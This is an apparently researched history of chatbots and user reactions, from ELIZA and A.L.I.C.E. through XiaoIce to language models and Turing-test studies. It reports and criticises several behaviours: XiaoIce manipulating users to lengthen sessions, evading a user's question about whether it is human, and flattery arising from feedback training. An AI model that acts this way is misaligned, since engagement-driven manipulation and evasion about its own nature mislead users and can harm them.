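The underscore stands for any words that come before "mother", so the pattern fits every sentence that ends in that word. The template contains the tag `srai` instead of a reply. This tag makes the program start again as if the user had typed only "mother", so the program uses the first rule and gives its reply about the family. Two more rules do the same for sentences with "mother" at the beginning or in the middle, so the author has to write the reply only once.

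The same tag can simplify a question. One rule turns "Do you know who Socrates is" into "Who is Socrates" and submits that instead, so one stored answer can serve many phrasings. Rules can pass their results to other rules in a chain, and a careless author can create a loop that never ends.

A.L.I.C.E. stores little of a conversation. A rule can check the last sentence the bot produced, so that the bot can respond sensibly when a user answers its question with "yes". A rule can also check the current topic or a few saved facts, such as whom "he" refers to. Wallace thought this was enough for most small talk, because people seldom need more than the previous remark to come up with the next one. As a teenager he knew nothing about sport, and he always said "No, who won?" when someone asked whether he had seen last night's game.

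Wallace improved on Weizenbaum mainly in how he chose which rules to write. Once A.L.I.C.E. was on the web, he could see what thousands of people typed to it, and a small number of remarks came up repeatedly. The software logged inputs that had no complete match, and a human editor, the "botmaster", wrote replies to the most common ones first. More than 500 volunteers contributed to the project. A.L.I.C.E. got better at answering what people were likely to say, but only because people kept writing new answers.

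The botmaster had no single measure of a good reply and could aim for one that was accurate, believable or funny. Wallace once measured how long conversations lasted after each of about 40 opening lines. "What is your favorite movie?" led to the longest conversations, and a question about the causes of the First World War led to the shortest. He also noticed that a bot could gather personal details by slipping questions such as "How old are you?" into small talk, where users would have had little reason to suspect a survey. From the answers, he worked out that about half of A.L.I.C.E.'s users were under 18.

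### Replies that other users had typed

Rollo Carpenter, a British programmer, built chatbots that didn't need him to write their replies. Jabberwacky went online in 1997, and its better-known successor, Cleverbot, followed about a decade later. Both store what people type to them, together with the lines that came before. When a user types something, the program searches old conversations for similar moments and replies with what a person said at that point.

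If enough people have answered "Are you a robot?" with "No, are you?", Cleverbot may well give that answer too. No programmer wrote this false answer, which was true when the original users typed it. Cleverbot can also claim to have a husband in one line and to be a schoolboy in the next, because the two lines may come from different people. It can sound more natural than A.L.I.C.E. for a sentence or two because a person wrote each sentence, though in a different conversation.

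### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

Microsoft released XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion meant to form lasting emotional bonds with its users. By July 2018 it had 660 million users in five countries. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that the company gave it the character of an affectionate 18-year-old girl after studying the conversations of millions of people. The team had treated users who did not swear or bully as desirable models for the character, and most of them were young women.

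XiaoIce gathered possible replies from several sources, and a ranking program chose among them. The system retrieved up to 400 from a database of earlier exchanges, some from internet forums and some from its own chats. A neural network trained on the same exchanges could produce up to 20 more, and the system also searched sentences from lectures and news articles. In 2018 about 70 per cent of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.

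XiaoIce's short-term memory started empty each session and recorded both sides of the conversation. A separate profile kept the user's age, gender, interests, occupation and personality from one session to the next. Other components estimated whether the user was happy, sad or angry and adjusted the reply. XiaoIce also had about 230 special skills, from reporting the weather to a "Comforting Me For 33 Days" programme that started when a user seemed extremely unhappy.

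The team's main measure of success was conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns between user and bot before a session ends. The first version had a CPS of 5. By August 2016 it had reached 23, where it stayed. Digital assistants averaged 1 to 3, and conversations between people in Microsoft's own user study averaged 9. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) states that for XiaoIce, a longer engaging conversation typically counts as a better one.

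To serve this goal, one component detected signs of boredom, such as "OK", "I see" or "go on", and introduced a new topic likely to interest the user, based on their profile. In a month-long test, it added half a turn to the average conversation. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a man who types that he is going to bed. XiaoIce mentions that it will dream of its favourite singer, he asks about the singer, and several turns later it sends him a song. In another example, a new user asks whether XiaoIce is human, and it answers that he will find out if he chats with it more.

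Zhou and colleagues anticipated the objection that a bot could inflate its CPS with tricks. A bot that keeps saying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may prolong one conversation, but users won't come back, so the team averaged CPS over one to six months. They also kept useful skills that shortened conversations, because they expected these to build trust. Averaging over months lowers the score of a bot that annoys users, but not of one that uses tricks to make them attached, and a count of turns cannot distinguish users who are enjoying a conversation from those who can't stop. The longest session on record lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presents such sessions as showing the bot's value in users' daily lives. Later the same year, Zhou and colleagues reported a 30-minute limit on sessions to protect users' health.

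XiaoIce comes much closer than ELIZA to meeting Carroll and colleagues' incentive criterion for manipulation. Its designers formally modelled each conversation as a series of decisions in which the program earns a reward for keeping the user talking, but engineers wrote many of the rules by hand, tested new features on some users and kept what worked. Much of the incentive therefore lay with the company and its engineers, whose choices about what to keep shaped the bot's behaviour.

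### How a language model writes a reply

XiaoIce's neural network built sentences one word at a time by estimating which word was likely to come next. Large language models do the same with far larger networks trained on far more text, and they need no database of finished replies.

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my", it gives "mother" and "boss" a fair chance and "Tuesday" almost none. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If c is everything that came before, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

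P(reply) = P(first token | c) × P(second token | c, first token) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a single word near the start of a conversation can change a much later reply. Because the choice is random, a model, unlike ELIZA, can also answer the same conversation differently each time.

In the first stage of training, engineers show the model an enormous amount of text with the next token hidden. Whenever the model gives the right token too low a probability, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts its billions of internal numbers, called weights. Simple word associations are enough for some predictions, but to reliably predict what follows "17 × 24 =" in texts it has never seen, a model has to do something that amounts to multiplication.

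A model at this stage continues text and does not necessarily answer it. It might follow the sentence about the mother with another paragraph of a novel. Developers therefore train it on example conversations in which a helpful assistant responds to a user. They then train it on human feedback. People choose the better of two replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. This training makes the chatbot more helpful and polite, and sometimes more flattering, since people tend to like agreement. Developers also train current models on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

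The company that offers the chatbot usually adds instructions that the user does not see. These instructions may give the chatbot a name, a tone of voice and a list of things to avoid, and they can turn the same model into a tutor, a sales assistant or a girlfriend. They serve the same purpose as ELIZA's script, but the script contained the actual replies. An instruction to be cheerful only makes cheerful words more probable, so the company can't be sure in advance what the chatbot will write.

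Ordinary conversation does not change the model's weights. The model can use what the user said ten minutes ago because the software sends it the earlier conversation each time a reply is needed. To carry information from one week to the next, the service saves notes or old conversations and inserts the relevant parts into the text that the model receives. For example, a companion chatbot may ask how a job interview went because the service saved a one-line note about it.

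Training such a system maximises first the accuracy of its predictions, and then the approval of raters or the number of problems it solves. The method does not require long conversations, but a company can still choose between versions of its chatbot by how often people come back, much as Microsoft did with XiaoIce.

### One sentence in three programs

In Weizenbaum's published conversation, the user types, "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother." ELIZA finds the keywords "perhaps", "I" and "my", and uses the rules for "my" because it has the highest rank. The script labels "mother" as a family word, and one of those rules matches a family word later in the sentence. The first reply on that rule's list is TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. With the two rules above, A.L.I.C.E. gives the same reply because the sentence ends in "mother".

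Changing "with" to "without" reverses the meaning of the sentence. The table shows what happens when each version is a user's first message. The language model's replies are invented examples of a typical response, since the wording varies between models and between attempts.

| Program | "… get along with my mother" | "… get along without my mother" |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY | TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY |
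| A.L.I.C.E. | Tell me more about your family. | Tell me more about your family. |
| Language model | What tends to go wrong when the two of you talk? | Are you thinking of moving out, or have you lost her? |

Neither ELIZA nor A.L.I.C.E. has a rule here that involves "with" or "without", so the change makes no difference to them. The language model takes in both words, and it learned in training how they affect the meaning of such sentences. If the user had mentioned a funeral earlier, the second question would probably be unnecessary. Drawing on that earlier remark would be a small example of the inference that Weizenbaum's stricter test of understanding requires.

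### What the later programs inherited

Shrager argued in 2024 that language models are more like ELIZA than like the programs of researchers such as Colby. He reasoned that the models do not explicitly represent meaning and have only a vast web of relationships between words, which serves as their script although nobody wrote it. He added that when a user changes direction or refers back to something earlier, the models are "essentially as lost as ELIZA".

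The remark about getting lost after a few exchanges no longer holds. The leading models of late 2026 can read hundreds of pages, answer a question about a detail near the beginning, and drop a subject and return to it later. They can also work through long tasks by themselves, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make things up and sometimes overlook details in very long texts.

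His point about representation is harder to settle, but PARRY suggests that an explicit representation may be the wrong thing to look for. PARRY had a number labelled ANGER that anyone could read off a screen, yet it understood hardly more of a sentence than ELIZA did. In a language model, whatever corresponds to the meaning of a sentence is spread across many weights and difficult to inspect. That makes it hard to say how much the model understands, but it isn't evidence that the model understands nothing.

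ELIZA's engineering approach passed through its copies to A.L.I.C.E. and the Loebner Prize programs, and more loosely to PARRY. Language models come mostly from decades of statistical work on speech recognition and machine translation, but they share ELIZA's conversational setup, in which a person types, a program answers in fluent sentences, and someone whom the user doesn't see has decided what character the program should play.

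Users' reactions may well have changed less than the programs have, and each needs its own evidence. The reactions of Weizenbaum's subjects aren't evidence of how much a language model understands, because the model produces its replies by a different process. A model's greater ability also doesn't show that its users are right to think it cares about them, since some people believed the same of DOCTOR. Someone who types the sentence about her mother might feel listened to by any of the three programs, although only the language model's reply depends on whether she wrote "with" or "without".

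## What early users and observers reported

Most of the testimony about how people reacted to ELIZA comes from Weizenbaum, who had firm views on the subject before he wrote the program. In 1962, while he still worked at General Electric, he published a short article about a program that played gomoku, a board game similar to Go. The program's strategy was simple, but he was struck by its "wonderful illusion of spontaneity". Weizenbaum (1962), in *How to make a computer appear intelligent*, took up a suggestion by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Observers call a program's behaviour intelligent while they can't see how it works, Minsky said, and often feel a little fooled once they can. Weizenbaum concluded that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool people, and he offered a measure of success:

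success = share of observers fooled × time until they catch on

By this measure, a program that fools half its observers for ten minutes scores the same as one that fools all of them for five. Weizenbaum meant it mainly as a jibe, and he added that programs so tangled that their own authors lose track of them "obviously have the highest IQ's". Shrager reprints the passage in full.

The formula does not specify what the observers are wrong about. One user may believe a person is typing the replies, while another may know a program is producing them but believe it understands her. The early reports about ELIZA include both kinds of users, and writers often don't distinguish between them.

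### The secretary who asked for privacy

The best-known user is Weizenbaum's secretary. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum writes that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to talk with it. She knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences while he watched, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

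In 1967 he cited this as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. He called DOCTOR "certainly fun" but repeated his complaint that it hid its misunderstandings. He wrote that people do that too, perhaps out of politeness, but that nobody can do it all the time without bad consequences.

Weizenbaum told the story again in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Berry and Ciston (2024), two of the researchers who worked on the recovered code, quote both versions, which describe nearly the same events. In the second, the secretary had watched him for "many months" and "surely knew it to be merely a computer program", and she asked him to leave after only a few exchanges. But he now used the story to show how deeply people became involved with the program and how readily they treated it as human. He wrote that very short exposures to a simple program "could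 induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The incident is weak evidence for that conclusion. Weizenbaum doesn't say in either version what she typed or why she wanted him to leave. He was her employer and stood close enough to watch her type. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them. She may well have found DOCTOR a good listener, but the story is also consistent with her only wanting to play with it unobserved.

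Pruijt (2006), in *Social Interaction with Computers*, reports that Weizenbaum saw his secretary confide sensitive personal problems to the program, which is more than Weizenbaum says in either passage. Pruijt is otherwise one of the more sceptical writers on the subject.

Everything known about the incident comes from Weizenbaum. Berry and Ciston went through the staff lists of Project MAC, the MIT research programme that supported his work, to identify the secretary. In August 2024 they added that they believed they knew her name "with a high degree of certainty" and were discussing how to acknowledge her.

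### The "young lady" in the printed conversation

Many retellings treat the secretary as the user in the conversation that Weizenbaum published, which opens with "Men are all alike." Berry and Ciston found no good evidence that they were the same person. In his 1966 and 1967 papers, Weizenbaum referred only to a "user", but in 1976 he called this person a "young lady". Someone who worked with him in the 1980s told Berry and Ciston that the secretary was the young lady, but they could not confirm this. They have also considered whether the woman was invented or a composite of several users.

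The user's lines change from one archived version to the next, which is some reason to suspect that the conversation is a composite. The table shows her replies after ELIZA says it is sorry to hear she is depressed and after its next question.

| Version | First remark | Second remark |
|---|---|---|
| Archive copy, 22 March 1965 | He's right. I am unhappy. | Perhaps I could learn to get along with father. |
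| Another 1965 version, also in a Project MAC report | he's right. i am unhappy | i need some help, that much is clear |
| 1966 paper and later | It's true. I am unhappy. | I need some help, that much seems certain. |

The mother, who has a large part in the published conversation, does not appear in the archive copy from March 1965. The wording stays the same after 1966. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* says he almost certainly either made the conversation up for his paper or greatly tidied a real one.

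The restored program confirms ELIZA's half of the conversation, so the doubt is about the human half. The conversation shows what ELIZA could do with a cooperative user, but it isn't an unhappy woman's account of feeling understood.

The ELIZA conversation that Weizenbaum published seems coherent to readers, as he intended. When he reprinted it in 1967, he said he hoped they had found it smooth and natural. He then told them that any continuity they had noticed was an illusion, except in the last reply, because ELIZA had answered each earlier remark without referring to the ones before it. Readers who saw a developing conversation had made the connections between remarks themselves.

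### The vice president at the teletype

Pruijt describes the published information about ELIZA's effect on users as "anecdotic". He finds one story hard to believe because it depends so much on coincidence. In it, someone sits down at a terminal without knowing that ELIZA is running on it, thinks he is connected to a colleague and loses his temper at the replies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also told the story, warned that it might be a myth.

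The colleague in the story was Daniel Bobrow of Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm where Bernie Cosell wrote his Lisp version of ELIZA. Bobrow's account, *A Turing Test Passed*, survives as a typescript in the Computer History Museum's archive. Bobrow wrote that a vice president of the firm came in at about nine one Saturday morning, hoping to use the computer for a sales demonstration. Someone had just got a Lisp version of DOCTOR running and had left a note on the teletype telling users to type all messages there and end them with a full stop. The vice president thought this meant the teletype was connected to the one in Bobrow's home.

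The vice president typed that he might be able to make some additional sales, and the program asked why he wasn't sure. He explained that his customers had never seen a demonstration, and it asked whether this meant very much to him. When he typed that this was ridiculous, it asked what he meant. He asked if there was any reason why he couldn't use the computer, and it told him to say more about his customers. Finally he asked Bobrow to phone him but left out the full stop that marked the end of a message, so the program didn't reply. He rang Bobrow, woke him up and demanded, "Why are you being so snotty to me?" Bobrow laughed, and it took him a while to convince the vice president that he had been arguing with a computer.

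The note makes the mistake much less of a coincidence than Pruijt supposed, and the missing full stop explains the silence that made the vice president so angry. Bobrow was also directly involved, although he clearly enjoyed telling the story. The interrogator in Turing's game is on guard, but the vice president had no reason to suspect a machine, so the program had a far easier task than the typescript's title suggests. He also didn't feel understood. He thought a person was answering him rudely, whereas the secretary knew it was a program and apparently wanted to continue.

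### Weizenbaum's warnings and Colby's hopes

Weizenbaum's worries about ELIZA began with the authority of computers in general. In the 1966 paper he noted that people increasingly based important decisions on computer output and, like ELIZA's users, had to judge how far to believe it. He wrote that ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of judgement that deserved belief. "A certain danger lurks there," he warned. The warning applies equally to an official who trusts a printout because the machine seems to know what it is doing, even if the official neither mistakes it for a person nor grows fond of it.

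Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist who later built PARRY, thought a program like ELIZA might treat patients. 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* traces his interest to his work in a big state psychiatric hospital, where even a monthly session with a therapist was more than many patients could expect. A program would cost less than a therapist, and people might speak more freely to it. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of computer terminals for psychotherapy in cities.

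In 1967 Weizenbaum did not object in principle to Colby's plan. He wrote that psychotherapy was not his field, that the material might conceivably lead to therapeutic developments, and that unsolved technical problems would delay the plan for a very long time. By 1976 he objected on moral grounds. He wrote that he had thought it essential for anyone helping another person with emotional problems to share in that person's experience of them and come to understand them, largely through empathy. He was shocked that a psychiatrist could consider leaving any of this to a program, and thought the idea revealed more about the psychiatrist's view of his profession than about what computers could do.

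The two positions differ on more than ELIZA's abilities. If help requires a helper who shares the patient's experience, a more capable program would still not qualify unless it had experiences to share. Colby's case depends on what patients would have without the program, which for someone who sees a therapist for an hour a month is nobody to talk to the rest of the time. The reports about early users don't give either argument much support. People's willingness to type freely to DOCTOR supports Colby only if doing so made them better, and their attachment to it counts against him only if it harmed them.

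Professional opinion of ELIZA was divided. Weizenbaum told the writer Pamela McCorduck that psychiatrists around Cambridge had become "instant converts" who bombarded him with praise and urged him to develop the program for therapy. Gardner Quarton and his colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital were more cautious, and Weizenbaum remembered them as allies against the enthusiasts.

Jeff Barnett, a programmer who worked with a copy of ELIZA in California, recalled in 2014 that an article in *Playboy* had prompted so many therapists to offer their expertise that his colleagues prepared a standard letter to put them off. A married couple, both psychology professors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), then came to see the program and burst out laughing. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* prints Barnett's account, in which they kept saying it was perfect until one of them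 recovered enough to explain that it was perfect for showing students how not to do this kind of therapy. Barnett was writing more than forty years later, and Weizenbaum had come to dislike the enthusiasts by the time of his interview, so neither man's account can be taken as representative of the profession. Together, the accounts do show that experts could form opposite opinions of much the same program.

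### The hospital studies of 1967

Quarton was also responsible for the first organised research with ELIZA. Quarton, McGuire and Lorch (1967), in *Man-machine natural language exchanges based on selected features of unrestricted input*, proposed the computer as a tool for studying conversation between two parties. When two people talk, each responds to the other, so a researcher who wants to know why one of them said something has to account for changes in both. With a program as one party, the researcher can apply the same rules to every participant, then change one rule and see what difference it makes.

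The three men worked at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, and they used Weizenbaum's program with the script called YAPYAP. Berry and Ciston reproduce an exchange from the second part of the study. A subject types that he or she has been very depressed, and the program responds with a request to hear more about these feelings. The subject answers that the feelings usually start on the way to work, and the program responds with a request for a little more detail.

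The researchers were mainly interested in communication. In a passage that Shrager quotes, they complain that plausible conversations often led to arguments about the machine's alleged intelligence and could distract people from what it might reveal about communication. The complaint is useful evidence because they were not trying to make ELIZA seem impressive. It suggests that people who saw the program running, under conditions that Weizenbaum did not control, also disagreed about what it was.

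Printouts from the experiment turned up decades later among the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. The researchers who recovered ELIZA's code know of no other surviving conversations between real people and the original program. According to Shrager, YAPYAP reproduces the computer's side of these conversations exactly. The printouts are better evidence of what people typed than the "young lady" conversation, since nobody rewrote them for publication. But they don't show whether the subjects felt understood or what they believed was replying.

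Some of what looked like emotional involvement may also have been people following instructions. Weizenbaum explained in 1967 that he told people about to use DOCTOR for the first time to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to drop the role. If they dropped it, the program's replies got worse remarkably quickly. An intimate remark from someone who has agreed to act as a patient is weaker evidence of attachment than the same remark from someone trying out a program.

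### Garfinkel's random counsellor

Garfinkel had the hospital printouts because he had worked with Quarton's group at Harvard in 1967 and 1968. He had founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday situations, and had been running experiments on conversation for two decades. In the first, in 1946, people asked questions and someone answered "yes" or "no" at random.

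He repeated the experiment in the late 1950s in a form much like DOCTOR. He told participants that the study was exploring new kinds of psychotherapy. Each participant used a microphone to ask a "counsellor" yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem. After each answer, the participant switched off the connection and recorded his or her interpretation of it. The answers came in random order and had nothing to do with the questions.

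The participants heard the random answers as advice. Some said they knew at once what the counsellor meant, as distinct from what he had said. If an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to find out what he "had in mind", or waited for later answers to make it clear. Suppose a student asks whether he should give up medicine, then whether he should stay for the final year, and hears "no" both times. He might take the two random answers as a recommendation to take a year off, and ask about that next.

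Garfinkel explained this by what he called trust conditions. People in a conversation assume that the other party is competent and is following the same rules as they are, until something goes badly wrong. If a remark is obscure, they let it pass for the time being. He also found that people who had worked to make sense of random answers were often more satisfied with the exchange.

He applied the same reasoning to ELIZA at a meeting with the hospital researchers in March 1968. He agreed with Weizenbaum that there was no mystery in the program, because anyone could state exactly what it did to a piece of text. But he argued that the rules supplied only half the conversation, and that nobody could understand what ELIZA was doing without "the other violinist". For example, anyone who finds ELIZA's question about the boyfriend shrewd has worked out for themselves what the boyfriend might have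 to do with bullies.

### Was it delusion?

Garfinkel and Weizenbaum agreed more about how the illusion arises than the word "delusional" suggests. Weizenbaum wrote in 1967 that if you told a psychiatrist about a boat ride and he answered "Tell me about boats", you would assume that he had some purpose in asking. You might also credit him with knowledge and insight, but you would be supplying all of this yourself. Weizenbaum added that people may stop thinking their conversation partner is clever when the excuses they have to make for him become too many or contradict each other.

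Psychiatrists normally use "delusion" for a belief that survives strong evidence against it. In 1967, Weizenbaum described a belief that gives way, as the vice president's did once Bobrow had explained. The word fits the secretary even less well, since by Weizenbaum's account she always knew she was typing to a program. *Beyond humanism* makes a similar point about current chatbots. Most companion and mental health chatbots advertise that they are artificial, and users can form a relationship with them without forgetting it.

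Garfinkel seems to be right that ordinary social skill explains much of what Weizenbaum saw, and that users need not have had anything wrong with them. They could still have been wrong about the program. Garfinkel's participants reasoned as people normally do, but they were mistaken because no counsellor had considered their problems. Someone who left medical school because of a random "yes" would have been badly misled, however skilfully he had interpreted it.

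Garfinkel deliberately set aside the question of whether what users believed about ELIZA was true. In a 1964 discussion, the sociologist Erving Goffman took it as obvious that witches are not real. Garfinkel insisted that a sociologist's job was to explain how people make witches real for one another, and he took the same attitude to the meaning that users found in ELIZA. This is a reasonable way to study conversation, but studying whether a chatbot deceives people also requires asking whether what they come to believe is true.

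His account also makes Weizenbaum's 1966 warning more serious in one respect. Explaining how the program works might protect users if they were deluded, but if they are using the same habits that let them talk to other people, an explanation may correct what they believe without changing how they respond. Those habits also make the designer's job easier, because the designer needs to write only the program's half of the conversation. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (2026) observes that ELIZA's replies asserted nothing about the person typing. They rarely contained anything that a user could find to be wrong.

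Garfinkel's participants found meaning in a counsellor's random answers, but we can't tell from this whether they would have found more in relevant ones. His experiment therefore doesn't show how much a program's replies contribute to the meaning users find in a conversation. Measuring that would require comparing people who received sensible replies with people who received random ones, without either group knowing which they had.

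In early 1969, Garfinkel and his student William Korn ran sessions at UCLA on LYRIC, a program that Leonard and Gloria Silvern had developed to teach physics and mathematics. They mostly tried to cause trouble, because Garfinkel thought people's unspoken rules for conversation become visible when someone breaks them. In one session he typed little except "Uh", "Um" and long rows of dots, until the machine printed MACHINE DOWN. In another, Korn answered the program's questions with the words of a Beatles song, and it eventually printed a message that it must return control to its supervisor.

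Korn also wrote a script called GABBER, which answered any sentence containing "my" with "Your what?", and two more scripts, PERM01 and PERM02, which randomised the replies so that nobody could predict them from GABBER's. Giving GABBER to some users and the random versions to others would have tested for the first time how much the rules mattered. But Garfinkel did not get the grant he applied for, and his archive contains only fifteen sessions with LYRIC.

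## Tests of whether people can tell a program from a person

Kenneth Colby's team came close to making the comparison Garfinkel never got to make, between sensible and random replies, when they tested PARRY, a program that imitates a paranoid patient. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a hospitalised patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked them which patient was the computer. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) reports that 41 replied and 21 of them (51 per cent) chose correctly.

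Psychiatrists know patients but might not recognise a program, so the team repeated the test with 100 members of a society for computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48 per cent) chose correctly. The 48 per cent that people often quote for PARRY is the computer scientists' score, not the psychiatrists'.

In the sample transcript, PARRY's replies often don't fit the questions. The psychiatrist asks why people stare at it, and it replies, "What about my looks?" He asks how it likes the hospital, and it says it doesn't communicate very much with others. A reader who expects a touchy, withdrawn patient has little reason to object to either answer.

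### Why a score near 50 per cent proves little

Both groups scored about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. With so few judges, though, the scores are imprecise. The usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval, with p for the share of correct answers and n for the number of judges, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Of the 67 computer scientists, 47.8 per cent chose correctly, which gives an interval of 47.8 ± 12.0 per cent, or 36 to 60 per cent. That range includes both guessing and a real ability to choose correctly three times out of five. If computer scientists had that ability, a test with 67 judges would fail to detect it more than half the time. The psychiatrists' interval is wider, at about 36 to 67 per cent.

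A year later, in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) tested a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random from the same stock of sentences, whatever the interviewer typed. They sent transcripts of this version, paired with real interviews, to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49 per cent) identified the program. Judges did no better at spotting the random version than the original, so their failure to spot PARRY can't be credited to its rules for fear, anger and mistrust.

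The rules did make a difference when the team asked other psychiatrists to rate the transcripts on specific qualities, such as bizarreness and thought disorder. On both, the psychiatrists scored PARRY higher than the patients and the random version higher than PARRY. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking which patient is the machine is too coarse a test to help improve a program. They had already conceded in 1972 that PARRY would fail if expert judges could conduct the interviews themselves.

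### The Loebner Prize and "whimsical conversation"

Judges asked their own questions at the first Loebner Prize contest, held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who was one of the referees, gives a critical account of it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people with no special knowledge of computing. Each judge conversed with six programs and two people. The organisers had planned for four people, but some of the rented computers failed, and the delay also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

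The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so they limited each program or person to a single topic and required judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". At the end, each judge ranked the eight programs and people from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for programs and those they took for people.

On average, the judges ranked the two people above all the programs. They classed a program as human in 8 of their 60 verdicts on programs. Five of those eight verdicts went to the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Two went to a program entered by Colby that discussed relationship problems, and one went to a program that simulated a seven-year-old.

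Weintraub's program used ELIZA's methods. When a judge said she was ready for some fun and asked for a joke, it replied that everybody talks about the weather and asked why she needed to tell it she was ready for some fun. A string of such replies would have looked like a malfunction on an ordinary topic, but here it passed for whimsy. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed the program, Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. The rule against trickery did not allow this.

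Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", because PARRY's irrelevant answers also suited its character. Weizenbaum had made the same point in a 1974 parody, in which he announced a model of an autistic patient that never responded and would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

Shieber also objected to the scoring. The judges knew that at least two of the eight were people, and after the breakdown there were exactly two. So a judge who mistook a person for a program also had to mistake a program for a person, or break the instructions. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases. He added that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above at least one real person.

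Shieber mainly objected that the prize rewarded the wrong kind of work. He imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight that began in 1492. The first winner would have springs on his shoes, and everyone else would spend the next year building bigger springs. Hugh Loebner, who funded the prize, had defended it by saying that people had been discussing the Turing test "but nobody was doing anything about it". Shieber replied that several thousand artificial intelligence researchers might disagree. The contest's later history mostly supports Shieber. Weintraub won again in 1992, and the contest ended around 2020 without anyone winning the grand prize.

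In the 1991 contest, three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human participant discussing Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them reasoned that no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Judges in later experiments also mistook people for programs.

### Eugene Goostman, aged 13

In 2014 the University of Reading held a contest to mark sixty years since Turing's death, and the organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that the organisers had treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark, so Goostman needed to fool judges only about 30 per cent of the time.

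Goostman's developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that this may have made the judges more tolerant of its mistakes. A boy of that age can't be expected to know much, and a foreigner may misunderstand questions or reply in odd English. The objection is plausible, but measuring how much a character helps would require testing the same program with and without it.

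### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the most informative series of such tests. Their series followed a much larger test, the online game "Human or Not", in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games and 60 per cent of games against a bot, according to *Who are you?* (2026). But the game had no weak program for comparison, so a bot's success might have meant only that players weren't paying attention.

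*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with ELIZA and real people. Visitors to a website questioned a single partner for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was human. GPT-4 passed as human in 6 to 50 per cent of games, depending on its instructions, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA and 66 per cent for real people. The 6 per cent figure comes from only 18 games, while the best version of GPT-4 played 855, because the software sent more players to versions that were doing well.

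Jones and Bergen's next test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), recruited 500 people and assigned them to roles at random. Judges took GPT-4 for human in 54 per cent of games, the older GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent and ELIZA in 22 per cent. Because judges usually detected ELIZA, the test could show a difference. This addresses part of the problem in Colby's study, where judges could not pick out even random replies.

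The claim that GPT-4 passed still depends on using 50 per cent as the benchmark. Judges took real people for human in 67 per cent of games, significantly more often than they did GPT-4. Someone who used these verdicts to sort equal numbers of people and GPT-4s would be right about 56 per cent of the time, which is poor but better than guessing. In a test with one partner at a time, a high score can also reflect a trusting judge rather than a convincing program, since a judge who takes every partner for human gives every program a perfect score.

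*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a 2025 test in which each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the judge had to decide which was the person. The pass rate is the share of games in which the judge chose the program as the person, so guessing would produce a rate of 50 per cent. The participants were 126 university psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers for research, and they played 1,023 games in total.

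| Program | Pass rate, students | Pass rate, Prolific | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 254 |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 247 |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 125 |

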